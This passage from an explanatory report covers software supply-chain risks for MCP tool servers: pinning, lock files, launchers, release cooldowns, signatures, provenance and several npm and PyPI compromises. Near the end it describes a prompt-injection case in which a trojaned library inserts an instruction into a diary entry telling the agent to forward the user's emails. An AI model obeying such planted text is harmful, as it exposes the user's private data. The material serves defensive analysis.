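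In He and colleagues' statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of open rules in a tree of n packages by about e^(−0.519 + 0.084 ln n). For 70 packages, that is a 15% reduction. The benefit shrinks as the tree grows, and beyond 498 packages pinning increases the number of open rules. This happens because npm can install several versions of one library. If the author pins an old `tool-sdk` that needs `web-request` 1.x while `calendar-kit` now needs 2.x, npm installs both, and each brings its own dependencies. Most other package managers allow only one version of each library, so He and colleagues expect pinning to have little effect there, but not to add open rules.

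They advise application developers to use a lock file instead, since it covers the whole tree. A lock file fixes the exact files only if it includes hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file has a different hash and the installer rejects it. PyPI does not count the output of `pip freeze`, a common way to record versions, as a lock file because it has no hashes. A hash does not distinguish clean code from hostile code, so if someone made the lock file while `header-reader` 2.4 was the newest version, every later installation from it would include the trojan.

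A Git commit also has an identifier calculated from its contents, but anyone with write access can move a tag, the readable label for a release, to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags. A commit covers only one repository, so on its own it pins less than a lock file does. Docker pins the servers in its MCP catalogue to source commits. When someone proposes moving to a newer commit, AI coding agents review the incoming code and a person makes the final decision.

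A container digest covers everything in the image, so it is the most complete pin in the table if the image contains the libraries. If the image's start command is `uvx diary-server`, the image contains little more than a launcher, which downloads the libraries when the container starts.

### A pinned server with 15 sets of libraries

A pinned server's dependencies can still change. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) reports that the network security company Corelight found this on an administrator's workstation in its lab. One MCP server there was configured to run a single fixed release, but it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, even though nobody had touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP SDK itself.

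In one week, the workstation's servers connected over 1,600 times to 11 administrative systems, including the firewall. A trojan in any of the servers' libraries would have run with the same access. Zorz reports no hostile code in the 15 sets, so the study measures exposure to an attack.

The workstation's AI assistants started the servers through uvx, and every configuration entry named an exact version, release tag or commit. One community server had a lock file with hashes, but uvx did not use it. According to Astral, uvx puts a tool's dependencies in a temporary environment, isolated from the current project. Each time that environment was rebuilt, uvx chose about 60 packages from PyPI again, following the version rules in the package's metadata.

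npm's ordinary lock file has a similar limitation. He and colleagues point out that it works only for the project at the top of the tree, and a package cannot pass its lock file on to the people who install it. The author of `diary-server` could test with a lock file every day without protecting a single user who starts the server through npx.

He et al. simulated a version of npm in which packages could pass their locked dependency versions on to their users. They assumed that the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages would review every update immediately and catch every malicious one. An attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages would then affect 76% fewer downloads on average. Under npm's existing rules, the same work would reduce affected downloads by 30%. No real team reviews that well, but the comparison suggests that much of the effort maintainers put into pinning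 is lost because the pins don't reach their users.

Most starts on Corelight's workstation reused a stored environment. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, while the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. If builds happen at random times, a workstation that builds every 48 hours has about a 5% chance of building during the roughly two and a half hours when PyPI served the trojaned LiteLLM. At that rate, about fifty of every thousand workstations running a server that accepts the bad release would install it.

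Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, and turning off update checks. The assistants started the installed programs directly, without a launcher. Over two weeks they started the five servers 457 times, and the lists of installed packages never changed. This was an easier test than the number of starts suggests, because an installed program would not normally add new libraries. Still, it confirms that none of the five servers updated its own libraries, and administrators can copy the method.

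### Two ways to count unpinned servers

Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. In the census of the official registry, Kraishan estimated that only 2.75% of servers had an unpinned dependency.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Kraishan searched each server's files for a dependency with no version rule, while Corelight checked what happens when a user follows the installation instructions. Suppose `diary-server` requires `tool-sdk>=1.26` and `calendar-kit>=2.0`. Both dependencies have a rule, so the census doesn't flag the server, yet a new installation may bring new versions of all five libraries. Even if the author pinned both direct dependencies, `header-reader` could change,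 and the server would still be among Corelight's 23. FutureSearch's 88% covers only the rules for one library, LiteLLM.

Corelight's percentage is rough. Even a random sample of 35 servers would leave a range of about 49% to 79%, and these servers were not chosen at random. The count also combines servers with quite different risks. A server that fetches libraries at every launch gives an attacker far more opportunities than one that fetches them only when someone builds an image. James Lagermann, who found the changes at Corelight, told Zorz that every administrator spoken to so far had at least one such server, but did not say how many administrators that was.

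### New files under an old version number

Pinning an exact version can fail to determine which code is installed, because a release on PyPI usually consists of several files. Python's packaging proposals define a release as one or more files that share a version number. These files typically include a source archive and several wheels, which are ready-built packages for particular operating systems or Python versions. Nobody can replace a file on PyPI, but until July 2026 a project could add new files to a release years after publishing it. A participant in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* explains that developers upload files one at a time, so PyPI has no signal that a release is complete.

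An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have exploited this. Suppose `header-reader` 2.3 had been available for two years only as a source archive, and the attacker added a hostile wheel for Windows. Installers normally choose a wheel over a source archive, so a Windows user who had pinned `header-reader==2.3` would have received the new file. If the user had installed from a lock file with hashes recorded before the attack, the installer would have rejected the wheel.

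PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. Developers first discussed the idea in January 2024 and took it up again after the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI knew of no attacker who had added files to an old release, and thought this was only because attackers hadn't realised they could.

The delay came about because some projects had good reasons to add files to old releases, such as supporting a new version of Python. Data posted in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* show that, for releases since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added a file at least 14 days after the release. A three-day limit would have affected 2,008 projects. But among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 that late. These projects can publish a new version instead, a small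 inconvenience compared with the risk to everyone who has pinned an old one.

A release remains open for its first two weeks. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because they cannot check whether a release is closed. For now, hashes are safer, and they also work on the day of release.

### Old code keeps its flaws

When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were already older than the versions uvx would have installed that day. An old version does not necessarily have a known flaw, and Zorz gives no count of flaws among the 40, but the gap will widen until someone updates the lock file.

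He et al. compared projects with and without pinned direct dependencies over a simulated year in which nobody updated anything by hand. Pinning raised the average number of libraries with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, an increase of 27%, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. A team that updates its pinned libraries every month would do better than these figures, because the simulation assumed no such updates.

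The risk of pinning a version depends on the kind of server. A busy remote server pinned to version 1.25.3 of the TypeScript SDK could keep sending one customer's answers to another long after the fix was available. A local server that uses stdio was safe from several of the SDK flaws of 2025 and 2026. A trojan, however, can steal from either kind of server as soon as it runs. The case for pinning is therefore strongest for local servers, and operators of remote servers need a quick way to install fixes.

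One compromise is to re-lock, or make a new lock file, at regular intervals. The command `uv lock --upgrade` looks for newer versions of every package, and Astral also documents an option that upgrades only one package. A weekly re-lock has about a 1.5% chance of falling within a given window of two and a half hours. But if it does, the new lock file directs everyone who uses it to the trojaned release until someone corrects the file or the registry withdraws the release.

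Lagermann's own servers get a nightly check for known vulnerabilities and, if it finds one, an update the next morning. For other people's servers, Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice on updates. OpenTelemetry's *Dependency management*, a guide for contributors to a software-monitoring project, rejects regenerating the lockfile on a schedule. Contributors instead refresh indirect dependencies on demand, with install scripts turned off. This makes accepting new code a deliberate decision, but fixes arrive only if someone remembers to request them.

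### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release that has been public for less than a set time. If the period is three days, a re-lock on the day of the attack would choose `header-reader` 2.3 and skip the trojaned 2.4. William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025. As Willison (2025) summarizes it, people usually spot supply chain attacks very quickly, so an attacker often has only a few hours.

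Recent attacks on popular packages were caught within hours. pnpm (2025) reports that removal took about 2.5 hours for `debug` and `chalk` and about 12 hours for the second Shai-Hulud worm. Datadog Security Labs reports that the malicious axios releases were discovered in roughly three hours. PyPI quarantined both LiteLLM and Telnyx in under four hours. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have blocked all five attacks.

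Waiting before installing a new release does not stop every attack. Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* covers 21 well-known incidents and finds that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in 2 and made no difference in 8. Four of those eight did not come through a package registry, and another was an accidental flaw. The wait would have blocked 11 of the other 16.

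The length of the wait matters too. A trojaned dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch stayed available for about five days in December 2022, so a three-day wait would not have been enough. Of the 11 attacks that a seven-day wait would have blocked, 8 clearly ended within three days.

These are famous attacks on packages that many people watch. A 2020 study cited by He and colleagues found that malicious packages took an average of 209 days to report and remove. Detection has probably become faster since then, but a trojan in an obscure library that a little-used tool server depends on could still last much longer than one in axios. Waiting a week before installing a new version of that library gives little protection if nobody examines the version during that week.

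A waiting period protects the user of a tool server only if the launcher applies it. Because uvx creates an environment separate from the current project, a waiting period set in the project's configuration file may not cover the server. PyPI recommends setting the period for the whole machine, in the global configuration of uv or pip.

The settings are easy to get wrong. Bun and pnpm both have a setting called `minimumReleaseAge`, but its value is in seconds in Bun and in minutes in pnpm. Someone who copies pnpm's seven-day value, 10,080, into Bun's settings gets a wait of 2.8 hours.

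Developers can also delay library updates. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing these updates, has offered an optional delay since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects with a Dependabot configuration (9%) had adopted the delay by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common general delay, chosen by 64.3% of the projects that set one. None of the 135 had dropped the feature entirely.

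GitHub announced in July, in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), that Dependabot now waits three days after a release before proposing the update, unless a project chooses otherwise. That default probably did more for the adoption of cooldowns than a year of advice. However, it delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes to a server's developer. A user whose launcher resolves the libraries from PyPI can still receive `header-reader` 2.4 within minutes of its release.

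Waiting also delays security fixes, so Dependabot exempts updates that fix a known vulnerability. The exemption works only if someone has recorded the vulnerability. When maintainers release a fix before publishing an advisory, or describe it as an ordinary improvement, Dependabot delays the update like any other. PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with vulnerability scanning.

For urgent fixes, PyPI shows how to set pip's waiting period to zero for one command and specify the exact version to install. Specifying the version prevents pip from installing a newer release of that package, but the waiting period is also removed for the package's dependencies. A user who installs a fixed `tool-sdk` this way could also install the trojaned `header-reader`. A user with an existing lock file can avoid this by upgrading only `tool-sdk` and leaving the other entries unchanged.

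### If everyone waited

*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that the evidence for waiting was gathered under conditions where most targets update quickly. If everyone waited a week, a trojan might go unnoticed that week, then reach everyone at once. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait rely on others to install the bad release and get hacked first.

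If everyone waited before installing new releases, there would be no early victims to warn others. How much that matters depends on who finds the trojans. McMahon found the one in LiteLLM because it crashed a laptop, and the discovery might have come later if nobody had installed it that morning. But security companies' monitoring caught `postmark-mcp` and two of the hostile Postman releases. Scanners can examine a new release while everyone else waits, so waiting would also give them more time to find a trojan before it had any victims.

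Datadog Security Labs expects some attackers to adapt by keeping their malware inactive until the waiting period is over. This would defeat detection that depends on victims noticing something wrong. Someone reading the code could still find the malware, but a scanner that only runs the package and watches its behavior could miss it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* concedes that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

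The free-rider essay proposes moving the wait to the registry. Each new release would wait in a queue while scanners and volunteer testers examined it, before the public could install it. The registry would also notify the project's maintainers, which could expose a release published with a stolen token before it did any harm. Users would not have to configure anything, so the queue would protect people who start tool servers through a launcher and don't know about waiting periods. The Debian operating system already holds new packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version.

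A queue at npm or PyPI would have to handle far more packages than Debian's, and it would also delay urgent fixes. Debian has a security team that speeds up exceptions, and the essay suggests that registries could fund similar work by charging companies for faster reviews.

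## What signatures and provenance records prove

Hashes in a lock file ensure that each install uses the same files, whether those files are clean or trojaned. Signatures and provenance attestations indicate who released a package and how they built it. None of the three proves that the code is safe, though people often treat them as evidence that it is.

| Claim about a file | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
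|---|---|---|
| It has not changed since someone recorded it | A hash | The recorded file was already hostile |
| A particular person or build process approved it | A signature | The signer is dishonest, or a thief used the signer's key |
| A particular process built it from particular source code | A provenance attestation | The source is hostile, or an attacker interfered with the build |
| Its code is harmless | None of these; someone has to examine the code | The reviewer or scanner missed something |

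The trojaned LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had correct hashes. PyPI lists a hash for every file it receives, and pip checks each download against the listed hash. This catches files damaged or altered after upload, but the attackers uploaded files that were already malicious.

After the attack, LiteLLM published hashes for 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images, and found that the contents of each matched the corresponding commit in its repository. The same comparison would have exposed the two trojaned releases, because their malicious code was never in the repository, but it would have missed malicious code that someone had added to the repository itself. LiteLLM also searched the files for malware, but only for traces this attack was known to leave.

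### How a build signs a package

A developer who signs releases with a personal key has to protect that key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets each build sign with a new key that is then discarded. Trusted publishing similarly uses short-lived credentials to upload packages. npm has offered it since July 2025, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026).

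Suppose the author of `header-reader` publishes to npm from a GitHub workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs for the project:

1. The author tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the package. This happens once.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token. The token contains the repository, the workflow and the branch, which is the line of development the workflow ran on.
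3. npm compares the token with the author's settings and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The build creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It sends the public key and an identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to that workflow.
5. The build uses the private key to sign an attestation, which includes the package's hash, the source commit and the workflow. It then discards the key.
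6. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log. The entry shows that the build signed while the certificate was valid, and the project can search the log for signatures it did not make.
7. Anyone who later checks the package computes its hash and compares it with the one in the attestation. They verify the signature, the certificate and the log entry, then compare the repository and workflow with the ones they expected.

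The last comparison matters because anyone can get a valid attestation for a package built from their own repository. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, distinguishes checking for the expected builder from checking only that a valid attestation exists.

### Who checks the attestations

PyPI expects attestations to help users notice a release that did not come through a project's usual process. This works only if the project's releases normally have them. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, so a release without an attestation would not have looked unusual during the attack.

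Trusted publishing is still optional on npm, and InfoQ (2026) describes it as "unevenly adopted". An installer that rejected every package without an attestation would probably fail on many ordinary dependency trees, since a single old library without one would block the install.

npm has a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, that checks the signatures and attestations of packages in an installed project. It is little help to someone who starts a tool server through npx, which downloads the code and runs it in one step. When PyPI began to accept attestations in November 2024, neither pip nor uv checked them during installation. Without such a check, a launcher installs a package in the same way whether its attestation is valid, names the wrong repository or does not exist.

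### Would trusted publishing have stopped the LiteLLM uploads?

FutureSearch argued that trusted publishing would have prevented the March attack. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook claims only that, with trusted publishing, a token stolen in a different context could not have been used to upload packages. This narrower claim fits the attack, which relied on a permanent PyPI token that trusted publishing does not require.

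LiteLLM would also have had to delete its old token, because earlier tokens can stay active after a project sets up trusted publishing. A token left active is a risk. In December 2024, according to PyPI, attackers compromised the GitHub workflows of the Python project Ultralytics and then its PyPI token.

Trusted publishing would have offered less protection against an attacker who could run code inside the release build. If a GitHub job has permission to request an identity token, every step in that job can request one. If LiteLLM had given that permission to the job that ran the Trivy scanner, a compromised version of Trivy could have requested a token and immediately used it to publish a release.

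Trusted publishing would probably have prevented the uploads the way they were carried out, because the attackers could not have stored the credential and used it days later. They would have had to act while the build was running, and they would have left traces in its logs. But the attackers might only have switched to another route. LiteLLM had already adopted trusted publishing when attackers published the trojaned version 1.107.0 through the project's own release pipeline on 21 October.

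### TanStack: a correct record of a compromised build

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 hostile package files under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. All had valid attestations with the right repository, workflow and branch. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA describes three steps:

1. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran code that outsiders had proposed, and did so with the project's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change containing hostile code.
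2. That code placed hostile files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's release workflow later reused.
3. When the release workflow ran, the hostile files read its identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

TanStack's real workflow produced the releases, so checking for the expected builder would not have helped. The attestations accurately described that workflow, but the attacker's code was running inside it.

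The SLSA project blames the TanStack compromise on the build platform rather than the attestations. Level 2 of its standard, which npm's built-in attestations reach, requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot plant files in another's cache and build steps cannot reach the signing credentials. Some reports said the TanStack packages had Level 3 attestations, but the project disputes this because the platform did not provide that isolation.

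Isolation would have blocked the second step of this attack, so the SLSA project's argument is sound, even though the project has an interest in defending its own standard. The project also concedes that Level 3 doesn't cover the unsafe workflow at the start of the attack, and that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still obtain a provenance record that meets the rules. On GitHub, software projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow that someone else maintains, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

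Both workflow runs that published the hostile packages failed because TanStack's own tests found a problem, a sign of trouble that was not in the attestations. By then, the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. SLSA suggests an alert for any release from a failed run, which could have shortened the exposure by hours.

Independent rebuilding would test the package itself, by having someone else build the same source on separate machines and compare the result with the published file. If the software always builds to an identical file, hostile code added during the build shows up as a difference. This could have exposed the TanStack packages and the March releases of LiteLLM. It would not have exposed the October release of Tensorlake, because the hostile files were already in the project's main branch.

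### Red Hat: a warning in the record

On 1 June 2026, attackers took over a maintainer's account at the software company Red Hat, created temporary branches in its repositories and added a fake release workflow to them. The resulting npm packages had valid provenance but contained a worm that stole credentials. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 32 such packages.

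*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm trusted a workflow's filename on any branch. Red Hat protected its main branch against unauthorised changes, but the attackers never touched that branch. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes attacks that used the same method. The fake workflow had the same filename as the real one, and the attackers disguised it by setting its displayed name to "Dependabot Updates".

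Red Hat's attestations recorded the temporary branch, so a user who accepted only releases from the main branch could have rejected the packages, but according to Proulx, nobody checked. TanStack's attestations included no such clue.

The publisher can make this check unnecessary. Each configuration described in GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) includes a repository, a workflow and an environment. An environment is a named set of rules on GitHub, and a project can restrict it to the main branch or require a person's approval. A fake workflow on another branch would then fail to get a token that npm accepts.

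In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

### People or build machines

Since these attackers exploited automated builds, one response is to have a person publish each release, which leaves fewer automated steps for an attacker to interfere with. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer as the most secure option today, provided the maintainer uses a strong second login factor. It recommends this especially for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers.

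But the attackers who trojaned axios deceived a maintainer, and a maintainer's computer can contain malware just as a build machine can. Moving releases from one machine to the other changes which attacks are easiest. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) similarly objects that trusted publishing confirms who published a package and by what process, but not whether someone deceived that person.

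With staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, an automated build uploads a release, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. GitHub (2026) says this separates build credentials from the power to release a package. Since September, maintainers can approve a release only after a malware scan has finished.

Staged publishing is optional, but it would have held the 84 files that the TanStack attackers published with a stolen token in a queue for a maintainer's approval instead of letting them reach users. A maintainer would probably have wondered where the files came from. The Tensorlake release would have been harder to catch because it came from the project's regular release process, and a maintainer might have approved it without checking its contents.

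GitHub has made other protections automatic. In June it stopped a common workflow component from fetching outsiders' code by default in the situations attackers most often exploit. It also limited how less trusted workflows can change shared caches. These changes address the first two steps of the TanStack attack. InfoQ reports that practitioners keep asking for signatures made by package authors themselves. npm has declined for a decade, arguing that the extra work would deter contributors.

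### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

Researchers at Bloom Security found that an attacker could sometimes use trusted publishing to release a new version of another person's package without stealing a credential or breaking into a build. Zorz reports Bloom's figures.

The problem was in step 1 of the process above. npm stored the repository's name, such as `owner/header-reader`, but anyone can register a name on GitHub once its owner has given it up. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check that number.

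Suppose the author of `header-reader` sets up trusted publishing, then renames the repository and forgets to update npm. An attacker creates a repository under the old name and adds a workflow with the expected filename. GitHub issues a genuine token for the workflow, and npm accepts it. The malicious release also gets a valid attestation containing the repository name the author entered. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories.

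Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million monthly downloads in total, or roughly 670 each on average. GitHub retires some popular names so nobody can reuse them, but Myers says the count includes only names an attacker could claim. It is not known whether anyone exploited the flaw.

The flaw may not have affected packages already published from the configured repository. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) says the attack worked only if nobody had yet published the package from that repository, because npm started checking the permanent number after the first successful release. Zorz does not mention this condition, and notes that GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether it retroactively linked older configurations to permanent numbers.

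Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer successfully publishes a release with it, and that first release ties the configuration to the permanent identity. An attacker who knew about the configuration could still claim an abandoned name within those 48 hours.

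*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom also blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do try to install such packages, but this one was vulnerable to a takeover and not necessarily hostile.

### What this evidence covers in a tool server

The official MCP registry checks who controls the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. For an npm package, it also checks that the package contains that name in its `mcpName` field, which stops a stranger from listing someone else's package as their own. This is evidence about who made the listing, but it doesn't show how the publisher built the package or whether the code is safe.

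A name can also remain in use after its owner loses control of it, as in the npm flaw. Earlier surveys found listed servers whose domains had expired or whose GitHub accounts no longer existed. A user who recognises the domain in a server's name may be relying on a check made before the domain changed hands.

An attestation for `diary-server` 3.1.0 covers only that package. The launcher chooses the five libraries when it installs the server, and each has its own attestation or none. The server's author could follow every recommendation for secure publishing, and users could still receive the trojaned `header-reader` 2.4. Checking where a tool server came from therefore requires checking every package in its dependency tree against the repository it is expected to come from.

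A signature on a container image covers everything in the image. If the image includes `diary-server` and its libraries, one signature applies to all six packages. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0 with cosign, Sigstore's tool for containers. It uses the same key for every release, so users can verify each image against a key they already trust, but anyone who stole the private key could sign malicious images. LiteLLM advises users to take its public key from a particular Git commit, whose contents nobody can change without changing the commit's identifier.

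A signature on an image confirms that the key's holder approved it. Signing the images in which Anchore found 263 critical vulnerabilities would not remove any of those vulnerabilities.

Users of a remote server have no package or image to check. The encrypted connection confirms the server's domain, but the operator can replace any library on the server without changing any file the user can see.

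### Signing the tool definitions

A host can at least check the tool definitions that a local or remote server sends. MCP does not require servers to version these definitions, so a description can change after the user has approved it. The simplest remedy is for the host to save a hash of each definition at approval and ask the user again if the hash changes. The scanner mcp-scan can already compare definitions this way.

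Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a 2025 proposal, a tool's provider would sign each version of the tool's definition. The host would verify the signature and ask for new approval when the definition changed. Unlike a hash, a signature could distinguish the provider's own update from an impostor's text.

Both would help against a server that first describes a tool as a weather forecast and later adds an instruction to read private files. They would also raise an alert when the provider corrects a spelling mistake. Users who see many harmless alerts may start approving them without reading them.

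More seriously, neither covers the code behind the definition. The trojaned `header-reader` could steal every key on the machine while the description of each diary tool stayed the same. `postmark-mcp` could have begun copying emails without changing its tool definitions. False information in a tool's results would also pass, since the host checks the definition before the tool returns anything.

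### An author who signs a hostile server

Suppose the author of `diary-server` is dishonest and has written a function that sends every diary entry to a private address, and described it as a backup in a comment. The author owns the domain in the registry listing, publishes from a protected branch through an isolated build, and signs the tool definitions. Every check succeeds, and all the recorded information is true. According to SLSA, even Level 3 isolation does not ensure that the source code was written with good intentions.

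The attestation still makes it harder for the author to show clean code on GitHub and upload something else to npm. If the build record is trustworthy, a reviewer can read the source at the recorded commit, know that the package came from it, and find the private address there.

Provenance can also expose an impostor when a genuine product exists to compare it with. A company could have required any Postmark server to come from Postmark's own GitHub repository. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the package but not obtained an attestation from that repository. This check would not catch the invented `diary-server`, because it is its author's own product and its attestation would name the repository a user expected.

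Under SLSA, a trusted verifier can examine the available evidence, such as build records, code reviews and vulnerability scans, and sign a summary of the result. Users then check one signature instead of repeating the review. For `diary-server`, the summary would be useful only if the evidence included a review by someone who had read the backup function and asked where the entries were going.

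## Whether one compromised component reaches many agents

A bad release can get through with its signature and provenance record in order. How much harm it does then depends partly on how many agents it reaches. The argument that one bad component can affect many agents has five premises:

1. Many tool servers share the same libraries.
2. A bad release of a shared library arrives without anyone deciding to take it.
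3. Its code runs with the access of the agent's user.
4. Agents act on what the server returns.
5. Stolen credentials open the next component.

If the premises about sharing, arrival and access hold, a trojan can steal keys from many people even if their agents never call a tool. An attacker who also controls a server's results may be able to steer the agent. One who steals a publishing credential can repeat the attack by trojaning another library.

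### Shared libraries

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, by Guo and colleagues, covers 8,060 servers that six marketplaces listed in the summer of 2025. The researchers collected the libraries each server declares and ranked them within each language. Python servers often use `pydantic` and TypeScript servers often use `zod`, both of which check that data has the expected form. `axios` and `requests` are popular for web requests. Many Go servers use `grpc`, and Java servers overwhelmingly use the Spring framework.

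Guo and colleagues call this a monoculture, after the farming term for a single crop that one disease can destroy. Java is the main language of only 126 of the 8,060 servers (1.6%), so they exaggerate when they warn that a critical flaw in Spring, a Java framework, could affect a large fraction of MCP servers. They also treat the concentration of servers in JavaScript (55.0%) and Python (38.3%) as a monoculture. But two JavaScript servers can use quite different libraries, and a flaw in `axios` doesn't affect a server that never installed it.

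The ranking leaves out libraries that other libraries bring in, which may be the most widely shared of all. A tool server's developer would rarely have a reason to list `debug` or `chalk` as a dependency, but Stacklok found that the official TypeScript SDK brings them in. *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that 99% of cloud environments contained at least one of the packages targeted in the September 2025 attack.

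The SDKs are also widely shared. Li and Gao assumed that every server depends on at least one SDK, and used this to separate real servers from npm packages that only have "mcp" in their names. Their filter would have missed any server that implemented the protocol without an SDK.

Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of host applications use an official SDK. That figure combines SDKs for several programming languages, so a flaw in the Python SDK would affect only some of those applications. The study also covers only open-source applications on GitHub, so commercial hosts may differ.

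There is good evidence that tool servers share libraries, but none of these figures measures the proportion of servers that have a particular library anywhere in their dependency trees. Estimating how many servers a given trojan could reach requires that number.

### Arrival without a decision

Cursor reconnected to an old tool server on Callum McMahon's laptop, and uvx fetched the newest version of the library that the server would accept. This installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 without anyone choosing it. The recommended installation for 23 of the 35 servers reviewed at Corelight could bring in new libraries in the same way.

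This follows from how developers package their servers, which they can change. James Lagermann, who led the Corelight work, notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that list them. Zorz reports that one vendor is now completely repackaging its server, and that a company hosting an exchange for AI agents has added the problem to its security reviews.

An abandoned server with an open version rule can run new library code that its author has never seen. The neglected server on McMahon's laptop had such a rule and installed a library that was six minutes old. Guo and colleagues found that 21.9% of servers had been inactive for more than a year, and they warn that these servers may keep unpatched flaws. That is a reasonable concern for servers that always install the same versions.

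With accidental flaws, automatic installation can work in the users' favour, since it can also deliver the fix without a decision.

### The user's access

The premise is correct for an ordinary local server, which runs with the user's permissions and any keys the host gives it. Stacklok notes that a container is an exception.

A trojan's use of that access depends on how its author wrote it. The code in the trojaned `debug` and `chalk` releases was meant for web browsers. Wiz explains that when someone visited an affected website, the code intercepted network requests and cryptocurrency wallets, then changed the recipient of a payment before the visitor signed it. Programs that used the packages only outside the browser were at lower risk.

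A tool server started through npx is normally such a program, so many servers may have downloaded the malicious code without losing anything. If the attackers had put the LiteLLM credential stealer in the same packages, it would have had access to the keys on every machine running those servers.

On a remote server, a bad library gets the operator's access instead, along with whatever the users send, including keys for other services.

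### Approval and start-up code

Majeed and colleagues found that, once a user has enabled a tool, 62.8% of the applications they could classify (1,076 of 1,714) let the model run it without further approval.

The most common combination of controls, in 40.0% of applications, is an activity log and a list of allowed servers or tools, with no approval step. Another 20.0% have neither a list nor an approval step, so the model can call any tool on any connected server.

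The 62.8% figure may be somewhat too high. A language model labeled each application after reading up to 20 of its files, and it counted an approval step only if those files clearly showed one, so it could have missed steps in other files. But when the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the labels were correct.

An approval step would not have protected McMahon, because the LiteLLM malware ran at start-up, before the agent called any tool. Malware that runs this early can steal a user's keys even if the user refuses every call.

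Approval can help when an attacker uses the server's results to influence the agent. *Exposed by Design* calls a compromised server an "amplifier" because its results enter the model's context, the text the model works from, and can lead the model to take further actions. Suppose `diary-server` includes the trojaned `header-reader` 2.4 but runs in a sandbox with no keys or network access. The trojan can still add an instruction to a diary entry to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. If the model follows it, the model calls a separate, properly working email server that has access to the user's account. An approval request for that call gives the user a chance to notice.

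That chance may be small. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes dialogs that cut off the dangerous part of a long file name. It also describes a note-taking server that asks for permission 50 times a day until the user approves everything without reading. Both scenarios are invented, but anyone who has clicked through a series of software warnings will find them believable.

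The damage a misled agent can do is probably growing. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent following an attacker's instructions can do more damage if it can delete appointments and send invitations than if it can only read a calendar.

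In the diary example, the host also had to be connected to the email server. Guo and colleagues found that 80.9% of 341 client applications supported only one server connection, which would rule out the attack in most of them. But that is the share of applications, not of users. Claude Desktop can connect to several servers at once, and it surely has more users than most of the other applications.

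Agents do act on what servers return, often without asking. The credential-stealing trojans described earlier did not need them to.

### Credentials and the next component

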